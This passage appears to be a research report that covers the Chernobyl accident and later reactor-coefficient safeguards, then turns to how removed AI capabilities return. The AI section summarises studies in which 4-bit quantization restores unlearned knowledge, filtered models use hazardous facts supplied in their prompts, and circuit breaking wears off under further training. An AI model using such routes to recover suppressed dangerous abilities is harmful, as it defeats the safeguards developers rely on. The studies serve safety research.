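| 14:00 | about 1,600 MW | – | Staff isolate the emergency cooling system; the Kiev grid controller postpones the test |
| 15:20 | about 1,600 MW | 16.8 rods | Margin is recovering |
| 23:10 | about 1,600 MW | 26 rods | Staff resume the power reduction |
| 26 April, 00:00 | 760 MW | 24 rods | Night shift takes over |
| 00:28 | 500 MW, then 30 MW | – | Power collapses during a change of controllers |
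| 01:03 | 200 MW | – | Power is stable; staff start a seventh pump, and an eighth at 01:07 |
| 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 6 to 8 rods | Computer stores data for a calculation made after the accident |
| 01:23:04 | 200 MW | – | Staff shut off steam to the turbine and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | about 200 MW | – | Operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | above 530 MW | – | Alarms for high and fast-rising power |
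| 01:23:49 | – | – | Alarm for high pressure around the core |

Dyatlov disputed the reading of 13.2 rods because the computer had left out 12 automatic control rods that were partly inserted. Counting them would have had to add only 1.8 rods to bring the margin up to 15, so his objection is plausible. The commission agreed that the calculation was unreliable. It still counted several hours of operation below 15 rods as a violation, but concluded that this did not contribute to the accident.

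The postponement raised the margin to 26 rods, because xenon was declining by the evening and operators could put rods back. If the test had gone ahead at 14:00, the second power reduction would have started from about 16 rods. But the delay also moved the test to the night shift and left the reactor at half power for another nine hours without its emergency cooling system. The IAEA's advisers saw operating for so long without that system as a sign of a poor attitude to safety, although they did not think it affected the accident.

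### The fall to 30 megawatts

At 00:28 an operator switched from the local automatic controllers, which relied on detectors inside the core, to controllers that regulated total power. The reactor's power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers called this an operator error, but they withdrew that judgment in 1992. The commission's two explanations were that the operator was too slow to balance the new controller, or that the local controller switched itself off for an unknown reason, possibly a disturbance in the water or steam flow.

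The operating procedures did not make clear whether the staff were allowed to raise the power again. They allowed it after a partial reduction, but after a short shutdown from below half power they required a margin of 30 rods, and Unit 4 had only about 24 at midnight. They defined a shutdown as a reduction to zero power without specifying whether this meant neutron power, which is inferred from the number of neutrons, or thermal power, the heat produced. The neutron recorder showed zero for about five minutes, while the recorded thermal power never fell below 30 megawatts, so the staff broke the rules only if "zero power" meant neutron power.

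The operators then withdrew rods to overcome the xenon and brought the reactor to 200 megawatts. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the operators could not reach the planned 700 megawatts. Dyatlov said he chose to stop at 200 because that was enough for the test, and argued that a reactor with a positive power coefficient would have had no trouble climbing further. His argument relies on what specialists learned later. The staff had believed from their own measurements that the coefficient was negative.

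Dyatlov also said that the planned 700 megawatts had nothing to do with safety. He had expected to test the main safety valves first, and one valve could release 725 tonnes of steam an hour. The commission's data support this explanation. At 200 megawatts the reactor needed about 240 tonnes of feedwater an hour to replace its steam, so supplying one valve would have taken about 600 megawatts.

At 01:06 the staff raised the feedwater flow to between 1,200 and 1,400 tonnes an hour to restore the water level in the steam drums, the tanks that separate steam from water. This was five or six times what the reactor needed. The cool water would have reduced the steam in the core, which lowered the reactivity, so more rods had to come out. At 01:09 the staff cut the flow to 270 tonnes an hour, and the water entering the core warmed almost to boiling.

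### The last minute

When the steam to the turbine stopped, the four pumps the turbine powered began to slow, and the total flow of water fell by 10 to 15% in 35 seconds. Dyatlov, citing a Kurchatov Institute calculation, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the water's density fell by 6 kilograms per cubic metre, which added 24 × 10⁻⁵ of reactivity, or about 0.05β. That change in density is about 0.85 percentage points of void, which would add a similar amount, 17 × 10⁻⁵, at Unit 4's listed void coefficient.

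The automatic regulator could handle such a small addition. The commission concluded from the recorded control signals that power did not rise during the rundown. The recording covers all but the last ten seconds before the operator pressed the button.

The commission could not find out why the operator pressed the button. According to Dyatlov, who stood about ten metres away, the control room was quiet and the shift foreman ordered an ordinary shutdown. The staff had agreed beforehand to press the button at the start of the test, when they shut off the steam, and Dyatlov did not know why the foreman had waited 36 seconds. Dyatlov had good reason to deny that the staff were reacting to an emergency, but there were no alarms before the operator pressed the button, which is consistent with his account.

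The first alarms came three seconds later. After seven seconds the flow from the four pumps on grid power dropped 40%, and steam pressure rose sharply. After nine seconds an alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst into the space around the core. By then the rods had travelled about 3.6 metres, roughly half the height of the core, and went no further.

A few burst channels were enough to destroy the reactor. The space around the core could vent the steam from two burst channels, and the commission estimated that three or four would raise the pressure enough to lift the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover. All the channels were welded to the cover, so lifting it tore them apart and jammed the rods. The remaining water then turned to steam throughout the core, adding most of the roughly +4β of reactivity that complete voiding would produce.

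### What started the power rise?

The official Soviet account of August 1986 attributed the power rise to the test itself. According to that account, more steam formed as the pumps slowed, power began to rise, and an operator pressed the shutdown button too late. American specialists modelled this sequence using the Soviet data, but their calculations did not confirm it.

The commission concluded that pressing the button initiated the accident. By then the Kurchatov Institute had compared 13 possible causes with the plant's records. These included a hydrogen explosion, sabotage, a broken pipe and a pump failure. The records contradicted all but one, the effect of the graphite displacers on the control rods.

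The design institute, NIKIET, disagreed in a 1990 report. Its calculations also showed that the scram pushed power into the bottom of the core, but not enough to damage the fuel. It argued that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps, steam entering the core from below, a small leak, or the disconnection of the slowing pumps before the scram.

At least one of these suggestions conflicts with the records, which show that the slowing pumps disconnected about six seconds after the operator pressed the button. The commission added that in four years nobody had produced a quantitative case for any outside cause. NIKIET also had an interest in the result, since an outside cause would take some of the blame off its control rods. Its own director had signed a letter in March 1990 that explained the accident without an outside cause.

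The IAEA's advisers declined to choose between the possible triggers. They thought a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident, so identifying the final trigger mattered less than the condition of the reactor. Dyatlov disputed the example of a broken channel, arguing that the escaping water would cool the graphite and reduce reactivity. Pressing the shutdown button is the best-supported trigger, but the evidence for it depends partly on computer models that did not fully match the records.

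### Three models and three seconds

Three Soviet teams simulated the scram in three dimensions. Annex II gives the peak power in each simulation as a multiple of the initial power of 200 megawatts.

| Team | Rise in power | Peak power |
|---|---|---|
| NIKIET | 3.5 times | 700 MW |
| Institute for Nuclear Power Plant Operation, with a Kiev institute | about 9 times | 1,800 MW |
| Kurchatov Institute | about 80 times | 16,000 MW |

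None of the three models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed, by which time power had to pass 530 megawatts. A constant reactivity of about +0.4β would have been enough, since prompt neutrons would raise power by two-thirds almost at once and delayed neutrons would supply the rest. The rough estimates given earlier for the positive scram and the boiling it would start add up to between +0.26 and +0.49β. Reactivity of the required size is therefore plausible, but the timing is harder to explain, because reactivity in all three models fell for the first second.

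Dyatlov thought the mismatch was smaller than it looked. The computer recorded times in whole seconds, so two events listed three seconds apart could have been almost four seconds apart. He added that one graph in Annex II fitted the alarms if the interval was nearly four seconds.

Uncertain starting conditions probably account for more of the mismatch. The calculation the commission considered most complete started from rod positions and detector readings recorded 70 seconds before the button was pressed. Whether D'Angelo's simulation could match the alarms also depended on the starting power profile.

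A small error in the starting conditions could greatly change the outcome. In the study that the commission relied on, changing the initial power distribution by 20% raised the total power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the initial level, and raised the number of fuel assemblies that reached a critical energy from 5 to 40. Even five is more than the three or four broken channels that could destroy the reactor.

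Simpler calculations can help explain how the fuel broke. The Nordheim–Fuchs model, a textbook description of a very fast power burst, treats the core as a single point and assumes that all the reactivity appears at once and no heat escapes. The burst ends when the hot fuel has absorbed enough neutrons, after an average temperature rise of

ΔT = 2 × (ρ − β) / fuel-temperature coefficient

With β at 0.5% and the magnitude of the fuel temperature coefficient at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per degree, a reactivity of +1.5β would heat the fuel by about 420°C on average, which is not enough to melt it. But in the three Soviet models, local power peaked at about six times the average. The fuel at such a peak would heat up by about 2,500°C, which would bring it close to its melting point. At +4β, the average rise across the whole core would be about 2,500°C. The energy released would be about 160 gigajoules, as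 much as the reactor produced in 50 seconds at full power.

These results fit the commission's account, in which a local burst broke a few channels and the loss of water then destroyed the rest of the core. They do not show which event added the first +1.5β of reactivity.

The three teams also ran their models with the changes that RBMK plants made after the accident, and in all three the reactor shut down quickly. Their predictions agreed for a core with weak feedback and working rods, but differed by a factor of more than 20 for the core that exploded.

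### From operator violations to design faults

The IAEA's *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, was the first international assessment. It blamed poor test procedures and "strong violations of basic operating rules". It also mentioned the reactor's positive power coefficient at low power, but not the positive scram, which the advisers did not know about.

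Soviet specialists knew that the reactor's design had played a role. On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, Volkov wrote to the director of the Kurchatov Institute that its causes were the control rods and the large void coefficient. But in June a government science council blamed only staff errors, and the Soviet delegation presented that version in Vienna. Western analysts then independently proposed the positive scram, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

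In 1992 the IAEA's advisers went back over the main charges against the staff, with the results below.

| Charge in 1986 | Later finding | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | No rule forbade it | Made the reactor less stable |
| Isolating the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did | None |
| Blocking the automatic scram for the loss of both turbines | Procedures required this at low power | The scram would have come earlier |
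| Running eight pumps | No rule forbade it, but some pumps exceeded their flow limit | Disputed, probably small |
| Disabling protection against low water in the steam drums | Protection at a lower water level stayed on | None |
| Letting the margin fall below 15 rods | Confirmed | Weakened and then reversed the effect of a scram |

In INSAG-1 the advisers wrote that the blocked scram would have saved the reactor. They later thought that it might well have destroyed the reactor, because it would have dropped the same rods into nearly the same core as the actual scram did, 36 seconds earlier, when the test began.

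INSAG-1 also gave the minimum margin as 30 rods. Unit 4's procedures required a shutdown only at 15, and the 30-rod limit came after the accident. Readers in 1986 were therefore judging the operators by a stricter rule than the one in force at the time.

The advisers kept part of their criticism of the staff. When the reactor did not reach the planned power, the staff changed the test without stopping to evaluate the new conditions. They also withdrew nearly all the rods to positions where even well-designed ones would have acted too slowly. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, updated in April 2026, divides responsibility similarly, between a flawed reactor design and inadequately trained staff.

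### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov rejected even this division, writing in 1991 that the design was the "sole reason" for the accident. He admitted that the staff had overlooked the fall in the margin below 15 rods, but blamed the lack of an instrument that could show it in time. The alarm system also gave no warning, although Soviet rules required one when an important quantity approached a dangerous value. He therefore argued that a reactor in such a condition should have shut itself down.

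Dyatlov also calculated how much the violation of the rod margin had added to the void effect. He cited a 1993 article by N. Laletin, in which changing the margin by 25 rods altered the effect of complete voiding by 0.5%. The fall from the permitted 15 rods to about 8 therefore added 0.14%, or roughly 0.3β. Dyatlov put the effect already present at 2.5 to 3%, or 5 to 6β, so by this measure the operators' mistake made a bad condition only slightly worse.

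The calculation agrees with the other estimates of the effect per rod, but it leaves out the scram. The difference between 15 rods and 7 hardly changed the void coefficient, but it determined whether the shutdown system worked. At 15 rods, a scram still reduced reactivity, although weakly. At 7, it increased reactivity for eight seconds.

Laletin's article also suggests that the test came at an especially bad time in Unit 4's operating life. The void effect is about twice as large in a core whose assemblies have similar burnups as in one with the same average burnup but a mix of new and old assemblies. Three-quarters of Unit 4's assemblies came from the first loading and had similar burnups, and almost all of its additional absorbers were gone. Its void effect may therefore have been larger than it would have been after a few more years of refuelling, and operators could not have known this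 from the procedures.

Dyatlov was right that the staff could not have foreseen an explosion. "Sole reason" still goes too far, because they knew they had departed from the test plan and had no accurate value for a margin that had a firm lower limit. When the power collapsed at 00:28, they could have abandoned the test instead of withdrawing more rods. The commission believed that a scram from about 00:30 onward would have damaged the core, but it wanted further studies to confirm this.

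### A permitted route to nearly the same state

Better discipline would not have removed the danger. In the commission's example of an automatic power reduction, described earlier, xenon could reduce the margin from 26 rods to below 15 within about an hour of the drop from full power, even if the staff followed the procedures throughout.

This route resembles what happened in Unit 4, which went from 24 rods at midnight to between 6 and 8 in less than an hour and a half. It is worse in one respect, because a reactor that comes straight down from full power contains more iodine, and so builds up more xenon, than one that has spent most of a day at half power, as Unit 4 had.

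The reactor would not reach exactly the same state if the staff reacted in time. At a loss of 11 rods an hour, the margin would take about another 45 minutes to fall from 15 to 7. Operators who noticed at once that the margin had reached the limit would start the scram while it still reduced reactivity.

The operators might easily have noticed late that the margin was too low, because the computer needed several minutes for each calculation and could give a wrong result while conditions were changing. The rule for a low margin was then not safe to follow, because it required them to shut the reactor down immediately, which meant pressing the same button. Following it became more dangerous the longer they took to discover the problem.

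### Would 700 megawatts have been safe?

Dyatlov rejected the commission's suggestion that a test at the planned 700 megawatts might have ended safely. He wrote that the RBMK had no safe power level, only more and less dangerous ones, and that it could have exploded at 700 megawatts too.

The margin gives the commission some support. At midnight the reactor was close to 700 megawatts and had a margin of about 24 rods, well above the 15 at which a scram still reduced reactivity. A test soon after midnight would therefore probably have ended in an ordinary shutdown, mainly because more rods were still in the core. But Dyatlov's warning applies to other events at that power, such as a major pipe break during the test, which could still have caused a runaway because the void coefficient was already large.

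## How are reactivity coefficients now kept within limits across the operating range?

Engineers have three ways to deal with a coefficient that changes with operating state. They can alter the reactor to keep the coefficient within a safe range, measure it often enough to catch any drift, or add protection that works even when the coefficient is unfavourable. RBMK plants have used all three since 1986. Pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the world, rely mainly on design and measurement, while the Canadian CANDU relies heavily on protection.

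### Changes to the RBMK

The table lists the main changes that Soviet specialists had reported to the IAEA by 1992.

| Feature | Unit 4 in April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Additional absorbers | 1 | 80 to 90 |
| Normal reactivity margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Fuel enrichment | 2% | 2.4% |
| Long control rods | Water below the graphite | No water column at the bottom, longer absorber |
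| Time for full insertion | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods that remove over 2β in under 2.5 seconds |
| Minimum power for steady running | None | 700 MW |

The absorbers and the higher margin brought the void coefficient down to about +1β. They also lowered the core's reactivity, so the plants needed more enriched fuel to keep running. This fuel lowers the void coefficient a little further.

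The redesigned rods leave no water at the bottom of the channel for the graphite to push out, so their first movement no longer adds reactivity. They also travel faster, covering about 1.75 metres in three seconds instead of 1.2 metres. According to Abagyan's group, the two changes together made a scram several times as effective in its first few seconds.

The fast system's rods move through gas instead of water, and a thin film of water cools the channel wall, much as the startup commissions had proposed in 1983. Engineers tested the system at full scale at the Leningrad and Ignalina plants in 1987 and 1988.

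The IAEA's advisers described the fast rods' 2β as a conservative figure that covers the reactivity added by a complete loss of coolant, but it does so only if the void coefficient is low. In Unit 4's core of April 1986, losing all the water would have added about +4β. If the water had boiled away quickly, the reactor would still have been at about +2β with the fast rods inserted, until the slower rods took effect. The fast system therefore depends on the absorbers and fuel that keep the void coefficient low.

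Control rooms now display the reactivity margin as a number, operators need two keys to bypass the emergency protection, and the procedures avoid running the reactor with inlet water close to boiling. At Smolensk 3, then new, engineers also installed a system that can vent the steam from nine or ten burst channels, compared with two in Unit 4.

The advisers said they had learned of most of these changes from Soviet specialists. Measurements published since then are better evidence about the void coefficient.

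### The warning about longer burnup

The IAEA's advisers said the benefit of the more highly enriched fuel would last only if plants did not use it to extend burnup beyond customary levels.

An assembly of 2.4% fuel contains about 460 grams more uranium-235 than one of 2% fuel, which could add roughly 4 megawatt-days per kilogram to the original design burnup of 20. If staff remove the assembly at the old burnup, most of the extra uranium-235 remains, and the fuel still absorbs a larger share of the neutrons. If they leave it in until the extra uranium-235 is gone, it ends up with as little uranium-235 as the old fuel did and with more plutonium-239. Both the loss of uranium-235 and the buildup of plutonium-239 raise the void coefficient.

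Longer burnup saves fuel, so plants had a financial reason to pursue it. The conversion from 1.8% to 2% enriched fuel had already shown that higher enrichment delays the rise in the void coefficient but does not prevent it.

Since the 1990s, RBMK plants have switched to fuel with an enrichment of 2.6% or more that contains roughly half a percent of erbium, a neutron absorber. Each new assembly contains its own absorber, so the core depends less on fixed absorbers that staff can remove. Erbium also counteracts the effect of plutonium. One erbium isotope absorbs strongly at about 0.5 electronvolts, slightly above the energy at which plutonium does. When water turns to steam, the neutrons reaching the fuel become more energetic, and the erbium captures more of them.

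This fuel allowed plants to remove many of the fixed absorbers and raise burnup well above 20 megawatt-days per kilogram. The advisers' warning concerned fuel without erbium, so the higher burnup does not by itself mean that the void coefficient has risen again. But erbium is used up too, and the composition of new fuel does not show the coefficient of the whole core, so the plants have to measure it.

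### Measuring the void coefficient of a running reactor

*Uncertainties in Processing the Experiment to Determine the Efficiency of the Section* (Prokhorov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) gives the range now permitted for an RBMK's void coefficient as 0 to +1β. The lower limit probably exists because, with a negative coefficient, reactivity would rise if steam in the core suddenly condensed.

Staff measure the coefficient by disturbing the flow of feedwater:

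1. They lower the automatic control rods a short way, which takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, and record how power and reactivity respond. This gives the reactivity worth of that length of rod.
2. They raise or lower the feedwater flow to one half of the reactor. Extra feedwater cools the water entering the core and reduces the amount of steam. If the void coefficient is positive, reactivity falls and the automatic regulator withdraws rods to compensate.
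3. They calculate the change in void from temperatures, pressures and flows, and the reactivity supplied by the rods from how far the rods moved.
4. They repeat the disturbance several times and find the coefficient that best fits all the results.

Each disturbance has to satisfy a balance:

(void coefficient × change in void) + (fuel effect × change in power) + reactivity from the rods = change in total reactivity

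Suppose power and total reactivity return to their starting values, the void fraction has fallen by two percentage points, and the rods have supplied +0.016β of reactivity. The void coefficient is 0.016β / 0.02, or +0.8β. As before 1986, this figure is an extrapolation from a very small change in void fraction to complete voiding.

Because the signals are small, the result depends on how engineers process the data. For example, it used to differ depending on whether staff had raised or lowered the feedwater flow. *Improvements in the procedure of determining the void reactivity coefficient* (Moiseev and Balygin, 2010) presents a processing method that greatly reduced this dependence and made the relative error many times smaller. A Russian patent by Moiseev and Fadeev, *Method for Evaluating Steam Void Coefficient of Reactivity* (2008), avoids the need for a special experiment. It uses the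 changes in feedwater flow that already occur as regulators adjust the water level in the steam drums, so a plant could check the coefficient during normal running.

Prokhorov and colleagues studied the uncertainty in the first step, which is finding the worth of the rods. Plants normally record data every half second, which captures only two or three points while the rods move. Recording about 20 points a second produced false spikes in reactivity because the recorded power changed in steps. After smoothing the faster data, they obtained void coefficients within 0.005β of the normal method's, so the half-second recording is good enough.

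Their results cover seven reactors:

| Reactor | Void coefficient | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Kursk 3 | +0.49β | ±0.11β |
| Kursk 4 | +0.79β | ±0.09β |
| Leningrad 3 | +0.56β | ±0.13β |
| Leningrad 4 | +0.82β | ±0.08β |
| Smolensk 1 | +0.63β | ±0.12β |
| Smolensk 2 | +0.64β | ±0.08β |
| Smolensk 3 | +0.48β | ±0.07β |

These seven, all in Russia, are the only RBMKs still operating in 2026. Every value is within the permitted range, although Leningrad 4's is below the upper limit by only about twice its stated error. The errors are 10 to 23% of the measured values, far more than the effect of the recording method, so most of the uncertainty has other sources. Prokhorov and colleagues name one, the engineers' judgment in choosing the moments at which to calculate the void.

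The researchers work for a Russian nuclear industry institute, so their account is not an outside check. They write that the void coefficient largely determines decisions about what to load into the core, so measuring it now affects those decisions.

### Why the minimum power still matters

These measurements come from reactors running at power, but a small positive void coefficient can still produce a positive power coefficient at low power. The table below repeats the earlier estimate of how much reactivity an extra 100 megawatts adds, using the same simple steam formula but a newer value for the fuel. Prokhorov and colleagues derive that value, −3.3 × 10⁻⁴ β per megawatt, from plant measurements.

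| Void coefficient | At 3,200 MW | At 700 MW | At 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4β (Unit 4 in 1986) | −0.01β | +0.10β | +0.21β |
| +1β (upper limit) | −0.03β | 0 | +0.03β |
| +0.82β (Leningrad 4) | −0.03β | −0.01β | +0.02β |
| +0.48β (Smolensk 3) | −0.03β | −0.02β | 0 |

By this rough estimate, a reactor at the upper limit of its void coefficient is neutral at 700 megawatts and slightly unstable at 200. The formula probably overstates the effect of steam, so real reactors may be more stable. Still, the result shows why an RBMK needs both a limit on the void coefficient and a minimum power. A 700-megawatt minimum would not have made the power coefficient negative with Unit 4's void coefficient, and a reactor with today's coefficients could still lose its negative feedback if operators held it well below that minimum.

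The minimum power level applies to steady operation, and a reactor still has to pass through lower power when it starts up or shuts down. During those periods it depends on its redesigned rods and fast shutdown system.

### A coefficient that burnup makes more negative

A pressurised water reactor keeps its water under enough pressure to prevent most boiling, so engineers focus on the water's temperature. The moderator temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity when the water warms by one degree. *Calculation and Measurement of the Moderator Temperature Coefficient of Reactivity* (ANSI/ANS, 2017), a US industry standard, calls it "a major designed-in safety feature". Like the RBMK's void coefficient, the moderator temperature coefficient changes as the fuel burns.

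The cause is boron, an absorber that operators dissolve in the water to offset the surplus reactivity of new fuel. Water expands when it warms, which leaves less water and less boron in the core. Losing water lowers reactivity because the core has less moderator, and losing boron raises it. With typical textbook values, the coefficient per degree Celsius is roughly

−6 × 10⁻⁴ + (2.6 × 10⁻⁷ × boron in parts per million)

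The coefficient is about −2 × 10⁻⁴ at 1,500 parts per million of boron, early in a fuel cycle, and −5 × 10⁻⁴ at 300, near the end. Above about 2,300 it would be positive. To avoid such a high concentration, designers can offset part of the surplus reactivity with fixed absorbers in the core.

In both RBMKs and pressurised water reactors, staff remove absorbers to compensate for burned fuel. This raised the void coefficient in the RBMK because its fixed absorbers stayed in the core when the water boiled, whereas it makes the temperature coefficient more negative in a pressurised water reactor because the boron is dissolved in the water and leaves the core with it.

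The coefficient needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a very negative coefficient is also dangerous. It adds a lot of reactivity when the water cools, as can happen after a sudden increase in feedwater flow. At −5 × 10⁻⁴ per degree, a 20-degree drop would add 1%, or about 2β, unless control rods or hotter fuel offset it.

### The American rule and the measurements behind it

General Design Criterion 11 in the US federal regulations (eCFR) requires that, in the power operating range, the net effect of a nuclear reactor's fast feedbacks "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity". The Soviet rule of 1974 had only called such feedback desirable and asked for proof that a reactor without it was safe.

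The American criterion allows a positive void or temperature coefficient if other fast effects outweigh it. Germany's licensing procedure was stricter and required proof that a boiling water reactor's void coefficient was always negative, as the European Nuclear Society's *Steam bubble coefficient* explains.

Operators cannot tell from a design rule alone what the coefficient is in a particular core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a model set of operating limits for Westinghouse reactors, therefore requires plants to check the coefficient against both its upper and lower limits. Staff check the upper limit after each refuelling, before the reactor enters its normal power range. They check the lower limit near the end of the cycle, within a week of full-power operation after the boron concentration has fallen to 300 parts per million. If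 the result is more negative than a warning level, they repeat the measurement every two weeks of full-power operation.

The NRC also specifies what a plant must do if the measured coefficient is outside its limits. If the coefficient is above its upper limit, the plant has 24 hours to restrict how far operators may withdraw the control rods, because inserted rods make the coefficient more negative. If it doesn't do so in time, it must stop the chain reaction within another six hours. If the coefficient is below its lower limit, the plant must shut down and cool to a specified condition within 12 hours.

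The first measurement is deliberately made in an unfavourable state. According to the NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.1.3, Moderator Temperature Coefficient (MTC)* (2015), which covers a newer Westinghouse design, the coefficient is highest when the reactor is hot and at zero power with all rods out. If it meets the limit there, it will also meet it at higher power. Staff at Chernobyl had instead measured the fast power coefficient close to full power, where it was most favourable.

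According to the same document, analysts calculate each accident using the worst value of the coefficient for that accident. They consider full and zero power, rods in and out, and the beginning and end of the cycle. The measurements then confirm that the real core lies within the range the analysts assumed, which the NRC says "can only be ensured through measurement".

The NRC also requires a procedure, which the RBMK's designers lacked, for revising the safety analysis when a measurement contradicts it. The reactivity measured in the core must agree with the prediction to within 1%. If it does not, the plant has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis and set any necessary restrictions.

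Some plants can skip the measurement near the end of the cycle if the core has first met a set of performance benchmarks. Westinghouse's *Clarification of Individual Control Bank Worth Benchmark Criteria in WCAP-13749* describes the company's method, which the NRC accepted. These plants rely more on calculation, but only after tests have shown that the core behaves as predicted. The exemption is also easier to defend because the coefficient changes slowly and in a known direction.

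### Living with a positive coefficient

Canada accepted a positive void coefficient in the CANDU and required fast, independent shutdown. Losing all the coolant in a typical CANDU would add about 1.5% reactivity, or 2 to 3β. Many of these reactors have two separate cooling loops, each serving half of the core, so a single broken pipe would at first empty only one half.

A modern CANDU has two shutdown systems, either of which can stop the chain reaction alone in about two seconds. The first drops cadmium rods into the core, with springs to accelerate them. The rods fall quickly partly because they move through a tank of low-pressure water, outside the pressurised fuel channels. The second system injects a solution of gadolinium, a strong neutron absorber, into the heavy-water moderator.

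Each of CANDU's two shutdown systems has its own detectors and trip circuits, and neither relies on the equipment that regulates power during normal operation. CANDU operators can therefore adjust power without using up the shutdown systems' absorbers, whereas RBMK operators used the same rods to adjust power and to shut the reactor down.

Canadian practice also requires that each system be unavailable no more than a thousandth of the time, which staff test while the reactor runs. If the two systems fail independently, both would be unavailable at most a millionth of the time. Their different absorbers and mechanisms make independence more plausible, although a shared mistake in design or maintenance could still affect both. The American rules adopt part of this approach, as Criterion 26 in the eCFR requires two independent ways of controlling reactivity that work on different principles.

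Even with fast shutdown, CANDU designers still have to calculate the largest void effect and how quickly it could appear, because two seconds is short enough only if the coolant cannot add too much reactivity in that time. Canadian engineers later designed a CANDU version with enriched fuel and ordinary water as coolant, which would have had a slightly negative void coefficient, but no one built it.

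## Which conditions of use restore an ability that an AI model was built to lack?

Researchers have measured how five conditions of use change what an AI model can do: the information in its prompt, the numerical precision at which it runs, further training, the amount of computation it may use on a task, and the software around it. In their experiments, knowledge that developers had filtered out of the training data usually stayed missing until someone supplied it, but knowledge that they had tried to remove from a finished model often returned without anyone supplying it.

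### Hidden or absent

Suppose a model cannot answer a question about a virus. It may never have learned the answer, or its developers may have trained it to suppress an answer it had learned. The model fails the test in both cases, but a suppressed ability can return by accident, because any change to the model may disturb the suppression. If the model never learned the answer, it can give it only when someone supplies what is missing, through a document, a search tool or new training data.

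To tell the two apart, researchers can change the model without adding relevant information. If the answer appears after they round the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or train it on unrelated text, the model already contained the answer. If no answer appears, this is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because some other change might still reveal it.

An ability can also be partly absent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters trained on text filtered to remove medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost almost nothing in other subjects.

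The filtered models had still learned some medicine. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. A filtered model can therefore know as much about a subject as a much weaker unfiltered model, and how much weaker depends on the filter.

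Small remnants in the training data can be enough to give a model an ability. GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in the English documents it was trained on. Records of its training data are therefore weaker evidence of inability than its architecture, which rules out processing audio. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. It also questions how well filtering can work where dangerous and useful abilities overlap, as they do in attacking and defending computer systems.

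### When the prompt contains the missing knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without potentially hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the main training data. They tested the models on facts related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves.

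On the standard four-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, not far below the unfiltered model's roughly 50%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance in that version, and above chance but below the unfiltered model in the multiple-choice version. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

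They then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the abstract. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still use information in a passage they were given.

Circuit breaking, another safeguard, is extra training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with this training had trouble answering even when the abstract contained the answer, a condition in which filtering failed. However, circuit breaking was much less durable than filtering under further training.

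The result applies to any model with a search tool, since the tool puts documents into the prompt. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts the same weakness in its own method, which confines knowledge to a removable part of the model. The paper tests the method only on models of up to 254 million parameters, using Spanish and biology articles from Wikipedia as the knowledge to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for tasks where the hard part is combining many documents or turning them into a plan, because a filtered model keeps its general ability to do both. They also see a possible benefit for developers who host their own models, since these developers could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge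 only for users they trust.

A safety case based on filtering therefore has to specify what the model can read as well as what it has learned.

### Numerical compression

Companies often compress a model before deploying it so it needs less memory and runs faster. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of levels, such as 256 in an 8-bit format or 16 in a 4-bit format. Quantization adds no information about any subject, so it is a good test for hidden knowledge.

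Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. With the methods that also protected the model's other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4-bit precision. At 8 bits, they behaved much as they did at full precision.

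They say this happens because unlearning changes the parameters very little, since larger changes would damage the model's other abilities. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 200. A 4-bit format can then store only values spaced 25 apart, while an 8-bit format can store values about 1.6 apart. If unlearning has moved one parameter from 30 to 33, the 4-bit format rounds both values to 25 and the change disappears. The 8-bit format rounds them to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives.

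Work in 2026 confirmed the problem and reduced it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also reports that 8-bit models give results close to full precision and 4-bit models give the worst results. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that older methods left about 13% of the knowledge of the news articles at full precision and about 54% at 4 bits. They concluded that the knowledge returned because the forgetting held only within a narrow range of parameter values. To widen that range, their method simulates the rounding during unlearning. It also changes only the layers most responsible for the unwanted knowledge.

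The table combines results from the two teams, which used the same news articles. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones. The older method is one of the six that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the last row adds the 2026 improvements to it.

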